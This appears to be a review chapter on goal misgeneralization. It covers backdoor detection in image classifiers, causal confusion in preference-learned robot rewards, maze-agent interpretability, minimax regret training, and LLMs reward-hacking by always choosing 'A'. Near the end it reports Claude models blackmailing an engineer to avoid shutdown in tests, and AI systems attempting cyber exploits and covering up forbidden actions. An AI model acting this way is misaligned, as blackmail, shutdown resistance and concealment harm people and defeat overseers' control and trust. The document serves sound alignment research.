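Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, report those experiments. They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 anomalous ones. Some of these had obvious defects that lowered their ordinary test accuracy. Others had subtle ones:

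- a backdoor, meaning that a small trigger in the image makes the model give a wrong answer;
- a spurious cue, here the number of the correct class printed in a corner of some training images;
- a class missing from the training data;
- training on images with blurred faces.

The explanations were images. Four of the five methods highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced the model's answer. The fifth, Caricatures, generates a picture that exaggerates what a layer of the network responds to. For each model, Denain and Steinhardt divided the average distance between its explanations and those of the normal models by the average distance among the normal models' explanations. A method detected a defective model if the model's ratio, averaged over 50 photographs, was higher than that of every normal model.

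All five methods caught most of the obvious defects. The counts for the subtle ones were much lower:

| Method | Backdoor (6 models) | Spurious cue (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Detection rates ranged from 17% to 100% for backdoors and from 25% to 100% for spurious cues, and were zero for the other two defects. These percentages are rough because there were so few models, and the zero for blurred faces comes from a single model. Still, Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy. Real auditors rarely have a dozen nearly identical healthy models for comparison, so a method that fails this test is unlikely to do better in practice.

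They also tested whether explanations could identify the images on which a defective model misbehaves. Their first results were mostly close to chance. In a revised version, the four highlighting methods separated images with a backdoor trigger from normal ones almost perfectly, though no method worked for every defect. The backdoor test supplied the triggered images, but an auditor would have to think of them first.

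### Rewards learned from human preferences

The workshop paper closest to alignment was about robots. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when nobody writes the reward down and a model learns it from comparisons instead. Someone looks at two runs of a robot and says which is better, and a neural network learns a reward r that accounts for these choices. For runs τ_A and τ_B, the model gives the probability that τ_B is the preferred one as

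P(τ_B preferred) = exp(r(τ_B)) / (exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B)))

where r(τ) is the total reward over a run. Training adjusts r until the observed preferences become as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on r.

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they used a hand-written true reward to generate the preferences and grade the final policy, but withheld it from the learner. They made 120 runs of varying quality by adding random actions to a good policy, and trained the reward model on 2,000 comparisons between these runs.

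The reward model was highly accurate at telling better runs from worse ones, even on held-out pairs. Yet the policies trained on it scored poorly on the true reward. One robot learned to spill the food in front of the person, and another hovered around without scratching the itch.

To find the cause, the researchers first gave a simple linear reward model only the features that mattered. For feeding, these were the distance to the mouth and the amounts of food in the mouth and on the floor. The resulting policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. They then added raw measurements, such as joint angles, positions and forces, as distractors. The success rate fell as they added more, even though the useful features were still there.

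The learned reward put a large weight on one distractor, the force of the spoon on the person. Successful feeding always involves touching the mouth, while most failed runs simply dropped the food, so force predicted well which run was better. A policy trained on this reward pressed the spoon against the person's head or torso. In the scratching task, the robot pushed the tool against its own base. With distractors present, larger reward networks generally did worse than small ones. Tien and colleagues took this as a warning about future models, but three simulated tasks with small networks are weak evidence for a trend.

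A policy could also perform badly because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to maximize a sound reward. Tien and colleagues could rule this out by using the *learned* reward to score two policies, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward consistently scored higher, despite performing badly, so a better algorithm would not have returned to feeding the person properly. The fault was in the reward model, which had learned the wrong cue, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the policy failed to obtain it.

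High test accuracy did not reveal this because the test pairs resembled the training pairs. Among ordinary good and bad runs, force and feeding were correlated. The reinforcement learning algorithm then searched for the highest-scoring runs and found ones with a lot of force and no feeding, which the comparisons had never covered.

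## Where the two views part, and what later evidence shows

The two groups in Baltimore could agree that when the CoinRun levels changed, the agent ran skilfully past the coin. They could still disagree about whether the agent had a goal or only a habit, whether more varied training is enough to prevent such failures, and whether the distinction matters for language models. Researchers have produced evidence on all three questions since 2022.

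### A goal or a habit

If the mouse in the maze game has only a habit, such as moving up and right wherever it can, its network should respond to walls and openings but not represent a destination. If the mouse has a goal in a stronger sense, part of the network should represent the destination, and changing that part should send the mouse somewhere else without impairing its skills.

The alignment researchers define goals by behavior alone, which does not commit them to this stronger prediction. A sceptic can accept this and reply that "goal" is then just another name for a learned cue, so it helps to look inside the network.

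In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze networks from the Baltimore paper. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They ran the network in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it learned to go to the corner" is too simple a description of this network.

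A statistical model that used only three distances in the maze predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, as if seeing cheese nearby triggered the pursuit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and pursues different ones depending on context, though a sceptic could describe the same result as two competing cues.

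The evidence from inside the network is harder to describe in other terms. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, high values appeared where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the dividing square then changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to +5.5, which often sent it to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese.

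This control was only partial. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location and was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the upper right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

A fixed habit of moving up and right can't explain these results, which favor the goal view. However, the 11 channels represent the cheese, which was the *intended* goal. Mini and colleagues had only a cruder tool for studying the corner. They compared the network's activity in two versions of a maze that differed in how high the top right corner reached, and used the difference as a "top-right vector". Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. The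 mouse's tendency to head for the corner could therefore still be a habit. To settle this, researchers would have to find a representation of the corner as a destination, change the location it represents, and see whether the mouse finds its way around the walls to the new location.

The answer would matter in practice, because the two diagnoses can call for different repairs. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models:

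- a transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action;
- a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), which predicts the reward in a given situation.

The agent uses the transition model to predict where many sequences of actions lead, then picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward. Improving the transition model should help the agent make fewer mistakes. But if a robot vacuum's reward model wrongly predicts a high reward under the dining table, a better transition model will get the robot to the table more reliably, even when the dust is in the hallway. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that usually improve generalization can be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

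This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it applies most clearly to agents that have these two parts. The CoinRun and maze agents have no separate planner, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how much such networks plan implicitly.

### Whether varied training is enough

On the distribution-shift view, the failure should disappear once the training data include enough cases in which the cue doesn't match the right answer. Alignment researchers have found the same in their own examples. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields protected the agents but earned no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had also trained in the period after the monsters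 were gone, and it collected apples then.

Shah and colleagues doubt whether designers can think of all the relevant variation in advance. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables for its user's meetings with friends, and keeps doing so after the pandemic starts, when the user would prefer a video call. The training data never included a pandemic, and countless other conditions are just as constant.

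Even when training includes cases that distinguish the intended goal from the one the agent learned, they may be too rare to matter. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has the coin away from the wall, and the coin gives 10 points. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 points per level on average. Training never reaches the optimum exactly, so it may well stop at a policy 0.01 points short.

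*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a different training objective. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Instead of maximizing the average of V, minimax regret training looks for the policy whose *largest* regret is as small as possible:

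min_π max_θ G(π; θ)

An agent that ignores the coin has a regret of up to 10 in a level that reveals this behavior, however rare such levels are. An adversary that picks high-regret levels will keep presenting them until the agent goes for the coin.

The researchers proved one theorem about each objective, on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of telling levels in training, and let ε be how far from the optimum training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. That policy loses much of the true reward if telling levels are common in deployment. This theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

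The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum also gets within ε of the best possible true reward after deployment. Because the policy can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels.

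The guarantee holds only if the adversary can find the worst levels, the reward is correct in them, and the levels the agent meets after deployment belong to the set the adversary can choose from. The bound is weaker if the agent sees only part of a level. But nobody has to know the proxy in advance, whereas last-layer retraining requires labels for the spurious cue.

The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. In two of them, a mouse had to find cheese, which was usually in a corner in one and on a dish in the other. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of telling levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with runs at zero and 100% for comparison. With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, the agents pursued the proxy until telling levels made up about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so there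 seems to be no general threshold.

The regret-based methods did better in most settings. The simpler method stores levels on which the agent has high regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner game, both methods worked when 1% of levels were telling. ACCEL worked at every share above zero in all three games, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, which engineers would rarely know.

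Without that information, the methods estimated the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent had achieved there. This failed badly in Keys and Chests because high scores in the telling levels were hard to reach by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The methods also could not amplify telling levels that never occurred, unless ACCEL's edits could create them.

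Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct an agent without training it on new levels. They paused a maze agent's training two thirds of the way through and showed runs to OpenAI's GPT-4. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese could not be told apart from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and fitted a reward model to its preferences. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this new reward.

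With the new reward, the agent did better in new mazes for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and about as well as before for the other three. The new reward didn't help when the cheese was always in the same corner, because going to the cheese and going to the corner then led to the same place in every training maze.

Both studies support the distribution-shift view of how to fix goal misgeneralization, because success depended on which situations the agent trained in, and nobody had to establish whether it had a goal. But the minimax theorems cover only variation that the designers built into the set of levels. A stricter test would compare agents from both kinds of training on a change that nobody had thought to include in that set.

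### Wrong goals and wrong rewards in language models

Shah and colleagues also tentatively suggested that goal misgeneralization had already occurred in a widely used kind of system. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a language model, on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training had contained mostly innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" earn the same reward.

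They labelled this only a "possible example" because the people who rated answers during training may have preferred the harmful answer. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If they did prefer it, the reward was wrong and the model learned what it was taught. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions had been inconsistent, which left the matter open.

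The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as separate ways for a model to become misaligned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that they can also occur together. The distinction is even less clear when rewards are learned, because spurious cues in the preference data can corrupt the reward itself, as Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) showed in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*.

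An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by using a reward that is certainly correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems. The reward was correct on every problem, but the right answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same problems with the options shuffled, then tested all the models on 135 new problems with shuffled options.

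Many models learned to choose A when the answer was always at A during training. After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. After training on shuffled options, it chose A 33% of the time and got about 67% right. The larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut, although the reward was the same, but Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model similar in size to one of them, did.

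The models had also written out their reasoning before choosing. Mishra and colleagues counted how often the reasoning reached the right answer but the model chose a wrong option. They did this once by comparing the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, and once by asking another language model to judge:

| Model | Number check, after "always A" training | Language model judge, after "always A" training | Judge, after further training on shuffled options |
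|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 29% | 11% |

The two methods give very different results for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact rates are uncertain. But both show that some models could still solve problems they answered wrongly.

The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers also posed a single moral dilemma 50 times in each version, and the model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A and never when it was B. Further training on shuffled options repaired the maths results unevenly. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions afterwards.

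This experiment confirms a central claim of the alignment researchers, that a correct reward is not enough, for language models too. It is weaker evidence that the models acquired a *goal*. The CoinRun agent used its skill at jumping and dodging to reach the wall, but choosing A takes no skill, and the models' mathematical ability did not help them do it. A model that always chooses A looks more like a device than an agent under the Baltimore definition. The moral dilemma also supports this reading, because the model's choice depended on the position of the harmful option, not its content.

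Anthropic has studied more purposeful misbehavior in its Claude models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally encouraged this. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests Claude acted on its own with software tools. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehavior, which would be surprising if the rewards were encouraging it.

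A distribution-shift researcher would expect the diagnosis to be a gap in coverage. The misbehavior was competent and goal-directed, as in goal misgeneralization, but it did not come from a proxy that had correlated with the reward. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from its pretraining text, including science fiction. In one test, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

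They then compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, using the average rate of misbehavior in three kinds of dilemma:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the tests reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of chats, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, did as well as the best of the sets that resembled the tests.

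Training on cases similar to the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Training on the advice chats improved both the test scores and the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

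Both views can explain the narrow effect of test-like training. A distribution-shift researcher would expect a fix to work only near the data that produced it, and an alignment researcher would expect behavior to change without a change in the underlying goal. Training on the advice chats carried over better, even though they resembled the tests less. This suggests that training can change something that affects behavior across many situations, such as the model's values or its picture of its own character, which favors the goal view, though not decisively. In another experiment, adding unused tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety training also helped, as the distribution-shift view predicts. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

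The problem persists. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported notable cases of unwanted behavior by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now focuses on using interpretability for current safety work, including tracing unwanted behavior to its causes inside a model.

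That kind of work could help decide between the two views. Researchers could look for an internal representation that is active when a model misbehaves in several unrelated situations, and change it as Mini and colleagues changed the cheese channels. If one change altered the behavior in all of those situations and left the model's skills intact, it would make sense to say the model had a wrong goal. If each situation needed its own correction, talking about a goal would add little to a list of the situations that training didn't cover.
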